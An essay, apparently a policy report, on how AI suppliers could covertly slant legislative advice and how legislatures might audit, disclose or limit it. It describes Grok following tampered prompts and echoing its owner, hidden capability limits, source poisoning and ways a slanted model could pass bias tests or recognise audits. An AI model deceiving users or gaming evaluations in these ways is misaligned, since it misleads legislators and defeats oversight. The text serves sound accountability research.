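| Training data | The developer, and publishers who allow or block collection | Which remedies the model knows about | Almost nothing |
| Later training | The developer | Which remedies it prefers, and how firmly | Almost nothing |
| System prompt | The developer, the company selling the product or the legislature | Anything an instruction can describe, such as a preference for grants | Only what they publish |
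| Filters | The seller or the legislature | Which requests the tool refuses or sends to another model | A refusal, but perhaps not a switch |
| Retrieved sources | Whoever runs the search system | Which reports the answer relies on | The sources it cites |
| Pages written for models to find | Anyone with a website | Which claims and remedies a search turns up | The page, but not always its purpose |

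Later training is harder for outsiders to inspect than a system prompt because it leaves no instruction to read. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the traits the company has trained into its models since early 2024. One is that it isn't the model's place to offer an opinion on sensitive subjects such as abortion and gun control. During training, Anthropic rewards the model for answers closer to these traits. A developer could use the same method to reward a preference for voluntary standards over binding rules, and nobody outside the company could find that preference by reading the model's instructions.

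A customer can also add a slant that the developer didn't choose. Anthropic notes that businesses using its developer interface can configure Claude to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. A firm selling state legislatures a bill-drafting tool built with Claude could therefore give it political instructions. A legislative aide couldn't infer much about that tool from Claude's even-handedness on Anthropic's own website.

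### Grok's instructions in 2025

The best-documented cases of steering concern Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 users found that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. On 14 May someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. SpaceDaily reports that Grok told one user its creators had instructed it to address the subject.

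xAI blamed an "unauthorized" change in both cases, according to The Decoder (2025). After the May incident, it said that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company then published Grok's system prompts, and promised new checks and a monitoring team on duty around the clock.

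These measures did not prevent another failure in July. xAI had told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The instruction was deliberate, but xAI presumably did not want that result, and it removed the instruction. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall of George Washington University says that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts.

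Another problem that month was closer to quiet capture. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with theirs. xAI explained that the model had inferred from being made by xAI that it should agree with the company. On that account, the slant served Musk but was accidental, because nobody had told Grok to favour his views.

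People noticed the May and July failures within days because Grok's answers were bizarre and many of them were public. The February instruction was subtler, since an answer that leaves out certain sources can still look normal. Users found the instruction because Grok disclosed it when questioned. An aide who receives a sensible memo with one remedy missing has no reason to question the model that way.

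### Visible and hidden filters

House Copilot is an example of open, deliberate control. It refuses when aides ask it to criticise parties or politicians. According to one response that an aide shared with The Washington Post, Copilot cannot write anything that "criticizes or condemns political parties, politicians, or political groups".

The rule is the same for Democrats and Republicans, but it may affect the party out of power more, because criticism is a larger part of its work. The rule could also get in the way of oversight, since a tough hearing question about a cabinet secretary's mistakes might count as criticism of a politician. But the aide can see the refusal, so she isn't misled, though she loses some time writing the text herself or using another approved chatbot.

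Anthropic briefly limited Claude Fable 5 in a way that users could not see. It made the model less effective at helping people develop other advanced language models, for example when they asked it to design the systems that train them. The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety published on 9 June 2026, said that these limits "will not be visible to the user". Two days later Anthropic revised the document and replaced the hidden limits with a fallback to one of its Opus models.

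Anthropic disclosed the policy from the start and gave a safety reason, that recent models could speed up AI development. The limits applied to engineering, not to advice on legislation. Still, Anthropic has a commercial interest in how quickly its rivals develop, and for two days it deliberately gave some users weaker help with AI development without telling them when it was doing so. A supplier could do the same with questions about liability for AI companies, and a slightly worse answer is much harder to notice than a refusal.

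### What the model reads

An answer about a current bill often depends on pages that the model finds while answering. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for, found and cited on the 2026 US Senate races. Training ends well before election day, so a model must get anything recent from web pages. Grok often read the New York Times, while Claude relied on Wikipedia.

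Another study found a more partisan selection of sources. Convovo, a research and design studio, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 per cent. They also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia.

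These figures don't show that xAI chose the conservative sources. Voter guides are written to advise people on whom to vote for, so a search for that advice will find them. A similar accident may explain the chatbots' voting advice in Japan.

But outsiders can also exploit the search deliberately. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network called Pravda in about a third of its tests. NewsGuard asked specifically about stories the network had spread, so the rate for ordinary questions would be much lower. The tactic should work best on subjects that few other pages cover, which include many provisions in bills. An industry could publish a dozen free explainers on an obscure rule and become the model's main source on it without contacting the supplier.

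### What suppliers want from legislators

AI companies have a growing interest in legislation. OpenAI disclosed spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Its president, Greg Brockman, was an early backer of Leading the Future, a campaign group that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million and wants national AI rules instead of differing state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards.

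The companies also take positions on particular bills. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI supports two Senate bills. One would ban people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates, and the other would require guidance on AI for election offices. On the same page, OpenAI says ChatGPT is designed not to conceal relevant facts or viewpoints in order to nudge users. An aide might well ask ChatGPT to summarise the arguments about either bill, and nothing obliges the chatbot to mention that OpenAI has taken a side.

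Cheap access gives suppliers another connection to government. In August 2025, OpenAI offered executive branch agencies a year of ChatGPT for $1 per agency. Anthropic's $1 offer that month also included Congress and the courts, though the offer alone isn't evidence of what Congress accepted or paid.

A nearly free licence is an information subsidy, even though it has an ordinary commercial explanation, which is that people who learn to work with one product often keep using it after the price rises. The lobbying, donations and discounts show that suppliers have a motive to steer, but nobody has published evidence that a supplier altered its model's advice to legislators to match its lobbying.

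A legislature can also use these public positions to find out what the supplier wants and check whether the model's advice tends in that direction. This is useful because a disclosure form does not show a model's leanings.

### When the government presses the supplier

Interests other than the supplier's could also shape a model. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A supplier that breaks these terms may have to pay for removing its model.

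In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending for the president, issued guidance on the order. Agencies must obtain basic information from suppliers, such as a summary of the model and its acceptable-use policy. They must also obtain a way for users to report answers that break the order's principles. Neither the order nor the guidance applies to what Congress buys. But if a supplier sells much the same model to both branches, changes it makes to satisfy the president's officials could also affect what congressional aides read.

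Pressure of this kind might reduce slant. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported OpenAI's test results before companies knew how to comply with the order. Fortune (2025) described Anthropic as highlighting its neutrality while the administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". Whatever their reasons, both companies published methods that outsiders can examine. The risk is that, because "neutral" is vague, a supplier that fears losing contracts may try to guess which answers officials would dislike.

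So far there is little sign that the order has moved the main chatbots to the right. Nearly a year after the order, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported a Washington Post test using more than two dozen political questions. ChatGPT's model gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly all its answers, and even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. But the test covered well-known disputes between the parties, and officials might care more about how models describe limits on officials' power.

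The executive also has stronger tools than procurement rules. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it, following a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. An office that depended on the model would have lost it at the executive's direction, without a vote in Congress. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models.

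In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a dispute with Anthropic. The company had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a similar designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

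The argument about influence applies to any customer and almost any supplier. If the Pentagon can't safely rely on a model that its maker might change, a legislative committee has reason to worry too. The court did not need to find that Anthropic had slanted any answer, so the ruling is evidence of what a supplier could do.

The greater danger for a legislature is that the officials it oversees can punish its supplier. Suppose a committee investigating military surveillance asks a model how Congress could restrict that surveillance. A supplier in a dispute with the Pentagon, or hoping for a Pentagon contract, would have a reason to prefer that the model suggest reporting requirements rather than cutting off funds. There is no evidence that any supplier has changed its policy advice for this reason. But the pressure could work without an explicit demand, and a supplier that gave in would have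 little reason to tell Congress.

Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School in Berlin, also worries about sudden model changes, outages and vendors' leverage. She told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, that governments need systems they can audit, with someone accountable for "who did what, when".

### How developers measure political slant

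Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests of slant, and both use a language model as the grader. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, which range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. The grader looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
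- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason.

On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (extreme bias), GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3, another older OpenAI model, scored 0.138. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 per cent. The models were most objective when questions were worded neutrally, and charged liberal questions biased their answers more than charged conservative ones did.

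OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The rate is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 5.75 per cent of American conversations on the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the share were similar for ChatGPT, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be about 0.17 per cent of political ones. The second figure would be more relevant to a legislative aide, who asks mostly about policy.

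Anthropic's test compares a model's answers to two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as persuasive essays for the Democratic and Republican positions on health care. The grader checks whether both answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. It separately records refusals and whether the answers acknowledge opposing views. The 2025 test used 1,350 pairs across 150 topics and nine types of task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96), Anthropic's two models (95 and 94), GPT-5 (89) and Meta's Llama 4 (66).

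The newest Claude models score higher on even-handedness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October 2026 Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 and its two smaller sister models 99 per cent, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) by The Stochastic Parrot, an AI-run news site. The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that score. In its own test of 36 mirror-prompt pairs, the two smaller models passed between 34 and 36, but 36 pairs are too few to distinguish 99 per cent from 90. OpenAI restated its method in October 2026 but gave no new score.

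Using a language model as the grader makes such large tests affordable, and its judgements seem reasonably consistent. Anthropic's usual grader agreed with GPT-5 on 92 per cent of individual judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85 per cent of the time. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

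Results also depend heavily on the task. GPT leaned strongly left in Schaul's test, but Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that it mostly wrote neutral texts on Swedish issues. The researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 issues and compared about 148,000 texts with the positions of Sweden's parties. Most models were usually near the middle, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. The middle of Swedish politics might be well to the left in the United States, so both results could be right.

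Convovo's election test produced the most extreme figures. Its researchers told the models to name one candidate without hedging. Grok picked the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers, and GPT picked the Democrat in 97 per cent. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. An aide comparing policy options would rarely ask this kind of question.

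### How a slanted model could pass

A test of tone can miss an omitted option because the questions already name the options. Suppose a tester asks a model to argue for ambulance grants and then against them. The model writes two excellent essays and passes. Neither essay needs to mention the insurance rule from the earlier example, so the test can't detect that the model never suggests it.

OpenAI's test comes closer, since one of the five faults it checks for is omitting a legitimate viewpoint. But the grader can flag an omission only if it can identify the missing viewpoint. OpenAI used GPT-5 as the grader, and a grader may have the same gaps as a model from the same family. OpenAI wrote reference answers to guide it, but chose topics from the main parties' platforms and prominent cultural disputes, where the rival positions are well known. The test also leaves out web search, so it can't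 detect bias in the sources a model retrieves.

An average can hide a slant on the few topics that matter most to a supplier. In Anthropic's 2025 test, each topic accounted for nine of the 1,350 pairs. A model that failed every pair on the regulation of AI companies, and passed all the others, would still score

1,341 / 1,350 ≈ 99.3 per cent.

There is no evidence that any model does this. But a legislature would learn more from the score on the supplier's own industry than from the overall score.

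### An audit of the options

A legislature could instead test which options its advisor suggests. A bipartisan panel would choose 100 policy problems. Fifty would affect AI suppliers, such as who pays for the harm AI systems cause or for the power lines data centres need. The other fifty, such as ambulance closures, would affect other industries. For each problem, the panel would list the serious options found in bills, research reports and proposals from groups on every side. It would then mark those that would impose costs on the industry concerned.

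Researchers would give the model each problem 20 times and record how often its answers included the costly options. They would test the same product that aides use, including its system prompt and web search, and repeat the audit whenever the supplier changed the model. The table shows an invented result.

| Problems | Costly options mentioned, old version | Costly options mentioned, new version | Change |
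|---|---|---|---|
| Affecting AI suppliers | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| Affecting other industries | 60% | 55% | −5 points |

The new version may give shorter answers, which would explain why it mentions fewer costly options for every industry. But shorter answers alone wouldn't explain why the drop is ten points larger for options that would cost AI suppliers money.

With 100 problems, the audit could detect only fairly large differences. If the change in mentions varied between problems with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the ten-point difference would be

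√(20²/50 + 20²/50) = 4 points.

The audit would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 11 points. The panel would need about 250 problems in each group to detect a five-point difference. Asking about the same 100 problems more often would help much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the problems.

Comparing several suppliers' models would help to show whether a slant is accidental. All are trained on similar texts, so they may share a gap on a new subject such as AI liability. But their makers disagree about some laws. If each model tended to leave out options that its own maker had lobbied against, similar training data would be a poor explanation. The panel could also mark options that would restrict the president's powers, and check whether a supplier's model offered them less often after a dispute between that supplier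 and the administration.

A supplier might learn to recognise the audit and improve the model's answers only on the audit's problems. The panel should therefore keep some problems secret, replace them regularly and submit them from ordinary staff accounts in the words an aide would use. It should also save every answer, because suppliers retire old models and nobody can test them afterwards. The panel's own list of options will have gaps, so the panel should add good options that only the models suggested.

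Even a clear result would not show why the options disappeared. The supplier might have trained the model to favour its own interests, or its lawyers might have asked for caution on laws that were before the courts. The search system might have stopped finding a useful report. Investigators would need the supplier's instructions, its training records or testimony from its staff to tell these explanations apart.

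## Would disclosure or limits on use help?

Disclosure rules could provide some evidence that an audit lacks, such as which memos a slanted model has affected. They might also make aides more careful and let voters judge how much their representatives rely on a chatbot.

An office or its supplier could disclose the use of AI, the questions and answers, the model's standing instructions and sources, and the supplier's interest in the subject. Most existing rules cover only the first.

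| Disclosure | Influence it would expose | Influence it would leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Reliance on a model that the member or the public did not know about | Which ideas came from the model, and whether it slanted them |
| Questions and answers | Framing, flattery, and ideas that the model suggested first | Options that nobody mentioned, and the reasons for the answers |
| System prompt and sources | Instructions to favour a side, or heavy use of one industry's reports | Preferences that the model acquired in training |
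| Supplier's interest | A motive to slant advice on the subject | Whether the supplier acted on it, and any accidental slant |

### Labels on AI-assisted documents

The *Ethical principles* of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide organisation of national parliaments, advise parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the name and version of the tool. If an audit later found that one version of a model tended to omit costly options, the legislature could use the labels to find the documents that version had helped to write.

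The guidelines are not binding, and few legislators seem to follow them. Suvanto and colleagues searched their recent British and Swedish texts for words such as "ChatGPT" and found no disclosure.

European Union rules on labelling AI content took effect on 2 August 2026, after those texts were published, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*. Minerva Suvanto thinks the rules may make Swedish politicians reconsider, but she calls the rules rather vague and notes that they exempt AI that only edits text. An aide who had a chatbot turn her notes into a motion might claim that exemption. Unbias the News' *Is AI becoming democracy’s little helper?* also points out that the EU's AI Act treats AI that helps judges interpret the law as high-risk, but has no clear provision for AI that helps legislators write it.

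The French National Assembly requires disclosure inside the institution but not to the public. In a 2025 survey of its staff, 64 per cent of respondents did not know whether they were allowed to use AI at work. The Assembly's leaders approved a charter that July and circulated it in October. According to a report by the Assemblée nationale (2026), staff must be open with their superiors about how they use AI, and they remain personally responsible for the work they submit. The IPU's *Building AI literacy in parliaments* (2026), which summarises a talk by an Assembly official, describes a duty to disclose AI use to members.

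The charter covers staff and outside contractors, but not deputies. The Assemblée nationale's booklet *Conseils pour l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2026) advises deputies and their own aides to check answers and protect data, but does not ask them to disclose anything. The Assembly considers AI-text detectors too unreliable for checking its staff's work, so the charter depends largely on honesty. A note under one table in the Assembly's report says that a secure internal AI helped make the table, but does not give the version.

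Politicians have good reason to keep quiet about using AI. *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that when Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, admitted to using tools like ChatGPT, his opponents attacked him scathingly and the story made global headlines. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, faced a similar backlash in October 2026 after he cited Google's Gemini to support letting the heads of investigative agencies attend cabinet meetings.

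Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, avoided that risk by waiting to disclose his use of AI. In 2023 he submitted a bill, written by ChatGPT, to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously, and he revealed its origin a week after it became law. Other legislators have announced their use of AI freely, and according to Unbias the News, doing so has become a form of self-promotion. If disclosure is voluntary, members will therefore disclose their use of AI when they expect credit for it, but not when they expect criticism.

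A compulsory label would solve that problem but might give members too little information. Suppose that 90 of every 100 memos carry the label, and that in five of those 90 the model has left out an important option. A memo picked at random has a 5 per cent chance of being defective, and a labelled memo has a 5.6 per cent chance (5 ÷ 90), so the label hardly helps a member decide which memos to check.

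A label that named the task would be more useful than one that didn't, because "AI suggested these options" calls for more checking than "AI corrected the spelling". Allen (2026), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies*, found signs of AI in speeches from all the major parties in Wales, and similarly argues that members of the Welsh parliament should declare how they use it.

### Chat logs from Washington state

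Disclosing the questions officials ask a chatbot and the answers they get reveals far more than a label saying AI was used. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes thousands of pages of chatbot conversations that two public broadcasters obtained through records requests to cities in Washington state. Bellingham and Everett gave the fullest responses. Much of the material was mundane, such as requests to format spreadsheets or soften the tone of emails.

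Some requests could have affected policy. An Everett employee uploaded a draft ordinance on tenant protections and asked which policy questions the city should consider. Planners in both cities asked for help with the documents that guide future development, and Everett's council later approved updates that included large paragraphs of ChatGPT's output.

The logs also show framing and flattery that readers would not see in a finished document. ChatGPT summarised 29 public comments on Everett's plan as showing significant concern about rapid development. The employee challenged the summary, thinking the comments mostly supported more housing. A council member who saw only that summary might have concluded that residents wanted less building. On another occasion, ChatGPT praised a proposed zoning policy for a low-income neighbourhood as "thoughtfully designed".

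Reporters could also check whether staff had followed the rules. In July 2024, Everett had told employees to label AI-generated material they released to outsiders for policy decisions. The following spring its mayor, Cassie Franklin, sent US Representative Rick Larsen a letter asking him to cosponsor a bill that would make it easier for cities to buy police drones. ChatGPT had written the entire letter from a three-sentence prompt, which the letter did not disclose. None of the records the reporters reviewed included a disclosure.

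Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, doubted that labels would be necessary, because AI was becoming so common. Everett's communications manager distinguished text that AI produces "out of thin air" from text that it helps someone improve, but many of the documents mixed the two. With a log, nobody has to classify them, since a reader can see what the person asked for and what the model contributed.

However, the released records included no conversations by elected officials. Lund had used both ChatGPT and Claude, but ChatGPT had not saved her chats because she had not logged in. She considered the work too transitory to fall under the state's record-keeping rules. Logs also don't show why a chatbot gave an answer. They show that ChatGPT praised the zoning policy, but not whether it would have praised the opposite policy as warmly.

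### Confidential advice

Publishing legislators' conversations with AI models would have a serious drawback. A member might ask a model for the ambulance bill's weakest points before she introduces it, or ask how to explain a vote against her party. If her opponents could read the conversation, she would probably stop asking or switch to a private account. Conversations may also contain constituents' personal details. The US Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress, and the House's drafting lawyers already keep members' requests confidential.

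This is a good objection to immediate publication, but not to keeping records. A nonpartisan office could inspect a random sample in confidence and publish only its general findings. If a model gave self-serving advice in one in 50 policy answers, an inspector who read 150 of them at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). She would easily recognise an open argument against regulation, but would find it hard to notice that the model had left out an option.

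Confidentiality also has to apply to the supplier. The French booklet warns that giving data to an AI tool usually means sending it over the internet to the supplier, which may use it for training. Without strict contract terms, an AI company could learn which rules a committee was considering while voters could not. That information would be valuable to a company that lobbies on those rules.

### Standing instructions and suppliers' interests

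Publishing a system prompt would expose crude steering, such as Grok's instruction to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk. The IPU advises parliaments to enforce transparency requirements on outside suppliers, but parliaments can do this only for tools they buy. In a 2026 survey of French deputies and their aides, 61 per cent of respondents said they used AI tools without a subscription. The Assembly has little say over the terms of those tools.

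Spain's Senate is preparing an inventory of its AI systems for its public transparency website, according to the IPU's *Introducing the AI Maturity Framework* (2026). With an inventory, journalists would at least know which suppliers to investigate. A list of sources for each answer would help aides more directly. An aide might notice, for example, that every report behind a piece of advice on ambulance grants came from ambulance operators.

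The closest precedent for disclosing a supplier's interest is lobbying disclosure. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, federal lobbyists report their clients, the issues and bills they work on, and roughly how much money is involved. They don't have to name the members of Congress they contacted or report what they said. The public knows what OpenAI spends on lobbying from these reports, but the researchers Serlin and You still had to infer most lobbying contacts from campaign donations.

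The law has also left much influence unreported. It generally exempts people whose lobbying takes up less than a fifth of the time they work for a client. The political scientists Herschel Thomas and Timothy LaPira (2017) estimated that roughly half of the people working to influence policy in Washington were not registered. Disclosure has made lobbying much easier to study, but showing that it has made lobbyists less influential is far harder.

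This law exempts written information that an official has specifically requested, which seems to include most of what a chatbot provides. An AI company must report its lobbyists' work on a liability bill, but it probably doesn't have to report its model's answers to aides' questions about the same bill.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can even do harm. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisors who had examined the jar more closely gave them suggestions. The estimators earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisors also earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimate was high.

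On average, advisors without the conflict suggested about $16, those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those whose conflict the experimenters disclosed suggested about $24. Estimators discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than estimators who did not know about the conflict, and their advisors earned more. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisors felt morally freer to exaggerate after disclosure, and had a reason to do so if they expected estimators to discount their advice.

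The finding about advisors may not apply to AI. A language model earns no commission, and nobody has shown that disclosing its maker's interests makes its advice worse. A supplier that had published a warning might feel freer to promote its own views, but it would have to change the model to do so.

The result for the estimators is more worrying, because it matches the experiments on AI, in which neither recognising a model's slant nor being warned about it measurably protected people. An aide who was told that her chatbot's maker opposes a bill would still not know how far to discount a particular answer.

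Disclosure works better when it changes the advisor's incentives. In later experiments, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisors choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. When advisors had to disclose the conflict, more of them avoided it, and the people they advised got better advice. An AI company can't easily give up its interest in AI law, but it could accept outside audits or agree not to change a legislature's model without notice. It would have more reason to do so if legislatures published its interests next to those of rival suppliers and considered those interests when buying.

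### Rules that limit how offices use AI

Limits on use aim to prevent harmful reliance on AI rather than reveal it. The US House issued its first guidance after a private meeting in 2024 with outside experts and about 150 chiefs of staff. The Washington Post reports that the current version bars staff from entering constituents' information into a chatbot, making deepfakes, or using AI to make personnel decisions or finalise legislation. A chatbot may therefore write most of a bill as long as a person finishes it. The garbled amendment summary from Anna Paulina Luna's office did not break any House rule.

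In theory, an aide who breaks the rules could lose access to AI tools, lose her job or go to prison, but nobody the Post asked knew of any formal discipline. The House relies mainly on aides to report their colleagues or themselves, and most of those interviewed did not know the rules. The limit on finalising legislation also comes too late to stop quiet capture, because a model has most influence over an agenda when an office is choosing what to propose.

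Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has stricter rules for her office. Her staff may use AI to streamline their work but not to generate final products such as floor speeches. They must take training, and the office holds unannounced spot checks. How well such checks deter people depends on how often they happen and how often the checker recognises AI text. If an office checked one document in 20 and recognised AI text half the time, an aide who broke the rule ten times would have about a 22 per cent chance of getting caught.

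Strict offices also face competition from lax ones. A Republican press secretary told the Post that her office could "churn out so many op-eds" if it were more comfortable with AI. She had recently caught her assistant breaking the office's policy.

British MPs disagree about which tasks to keep free of AI. In PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*, the Conservative Ben Obese-Jecty calls it unacceptable to use ChatGPT for letters to constituents. Labour's Charlotte Nichols avoids AI but can see its value for press releases. Luke Evans, a Conservative who is helping to test Copilot in Parliament, supports using it to summarise briefings. He would worry about anyone outsourcing "opinions or ideas", which is the concern closest to quiet capture.

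### The proposed California amendment

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, plans to introduce a state constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). Two-thirds of each chamber would have to approve it before it went to voters. Krell chose an amendment over an ordinary bill partly because she wants voters to discuss what AI's role should be.

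The amendment would invalidate a law if AI had replaced human decision-making in creating it. Krell did not explain who would decide whether that had happened, or how. The amendment would not ban AI drafting outright, and legislators could still use AI for research and analysis, and to compile, compare and summarise laws.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, shares some of Krell's concerns and warns that legislators who depend on AI may never learn to write laws. But he objects that a rule like hers needs to be precise about "what it is that can't be used by whom". Krell's standard is hard to apply because people vote on every law. If their votes count as human decision-making, the amendment would invalidate almost nothing, and if votes are not enough, a court would have to decide how much of a bill a model may supply.

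Suppose a California legislator asks a model how to keep rural ambulance services open. She chooses grants from its list, the model drafts the bill, and her aide checks every line. People made a decision at each stage, so the bill would probably survive a limit on AI use. But the model determined which options they saw, and its list left out an insurance rule.

Proof would also be difficult. American courts, including California's, have traditionally accepted a bill that the legislature's officers have certified, without investigating how it passed. The amendment could create an exception, but the two sides would then fight over drafts, chat logs and aides' testimony. An insurer that disliked a new law on ambulance charges could use the amendment to attack it, whatever the law's merits. The threat of such lawsuits would also discourage members from being open about using AI, since an honest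 label or a saved conversation could become evidence against their own laws.

A narrower rule could apply to specific tasks and people. A committee might require its aides to write their own list of options before they consult a model, which would leave a record of what the model added. It might also forbid them to use a supplier's model to choose witnesses for hearings on bills that affect the supplier. For bills on AI, that would exclude nearly every commercial model. An aide who broke the rule could lose access to the tool, so that one office's mistake did not deprive the public of a useful law.

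### What voters accept

Voters seem to make a distinction similar to Krell's between a tool and a decision-maker. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people surveyed in Britain and Japan were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but deeply resistant to handing democratic decisions to machines. But Suvanto and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara in which nearly half of British respondents did not support parliamentarians using AI assistants.

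Other surveys measure a different worry. The Chalmers article cites a Swedish survey in which 88 per cent of people were quite or very concerned that false information from AI could influence elections. Someone with that concern could still be happy for her representative to summarise reports with a chatbot.

Voters who accept AI as a tool may not realise how much a tool can influence a decision. Researchers could describe the same ambulance bill to everyone in a survey and randomly vary one sentence about how the office wrote it. One group would read that AI corrected the wording, a second that it suggested the options, and a third that it suggested the options while its maker was lobbying on the bill. If support fell only in the third group, voters would mind the conflict of interest more than the AI, and a label disclosing only the use of AI would omit what they most wanted to know.

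## Would several advisors, or a public one, help?

A second advisor could tell an aide what the first one left out, while a disclosure rule can only warn her that something may be missing. Congressional committees already call opposing witnesses so that each can fill in what the other omits. How well a second AI model would do this depends on how much its gaps and its maker's interests differ from those of the first. A legislature could also run its own advisor, though whoever controlled it could slant it too.

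### Why rival advisors reveal more

In 1989 the political scientists Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel modelled a legislature that takes advice from two better-informed committee members. One wants a higher figure than would suit the legislature, and the other wants a lower one. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, explain that in this model the legislature learns less as the members' biases grow. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan later showed, in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (Krishna 2001), that the legislature could learn everything the members know if it can choose any policy, but not if it must either accept one member's proposal or keep the status quo.

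In the ambulance budget example, the right figure lies between zero and $100 million, and an advisor who wanted $10 million too much could credibly tell the aide only whether it was above or below $30 million. Suppose the aide also consults an advisor from a taxpayers' group, who wants $10 million too little, and both advisors know the right figure. She tells them that if their figures match, she will adopt that figure, and if they differ, she will choose a figure more than $20 million away from both.

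If the right figure is $40 million, the operators' advisor would like her to choose $50 million. But if he says $50 million while his rival says $40 million, she might choose $75 million, which is further from the $50 million he wants than $40 million is. His rival faces the same problem, so each does best to be honest if the other is. She can always find a suitable figure, because the two ranges she must avoid cover at most $80 million of the $100 million.

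The scheme fails if the advisors can agree on a lie. Two advisors who both wanted $50 million could both report that figure. Opposed advisors can't agree on a lie, because any false figure that one of them prefers to the truth is worse than the truth for the other. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan study a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. She never gains by consulting both if they are biased in the same direction, but always does if they are biased in opposite directions.

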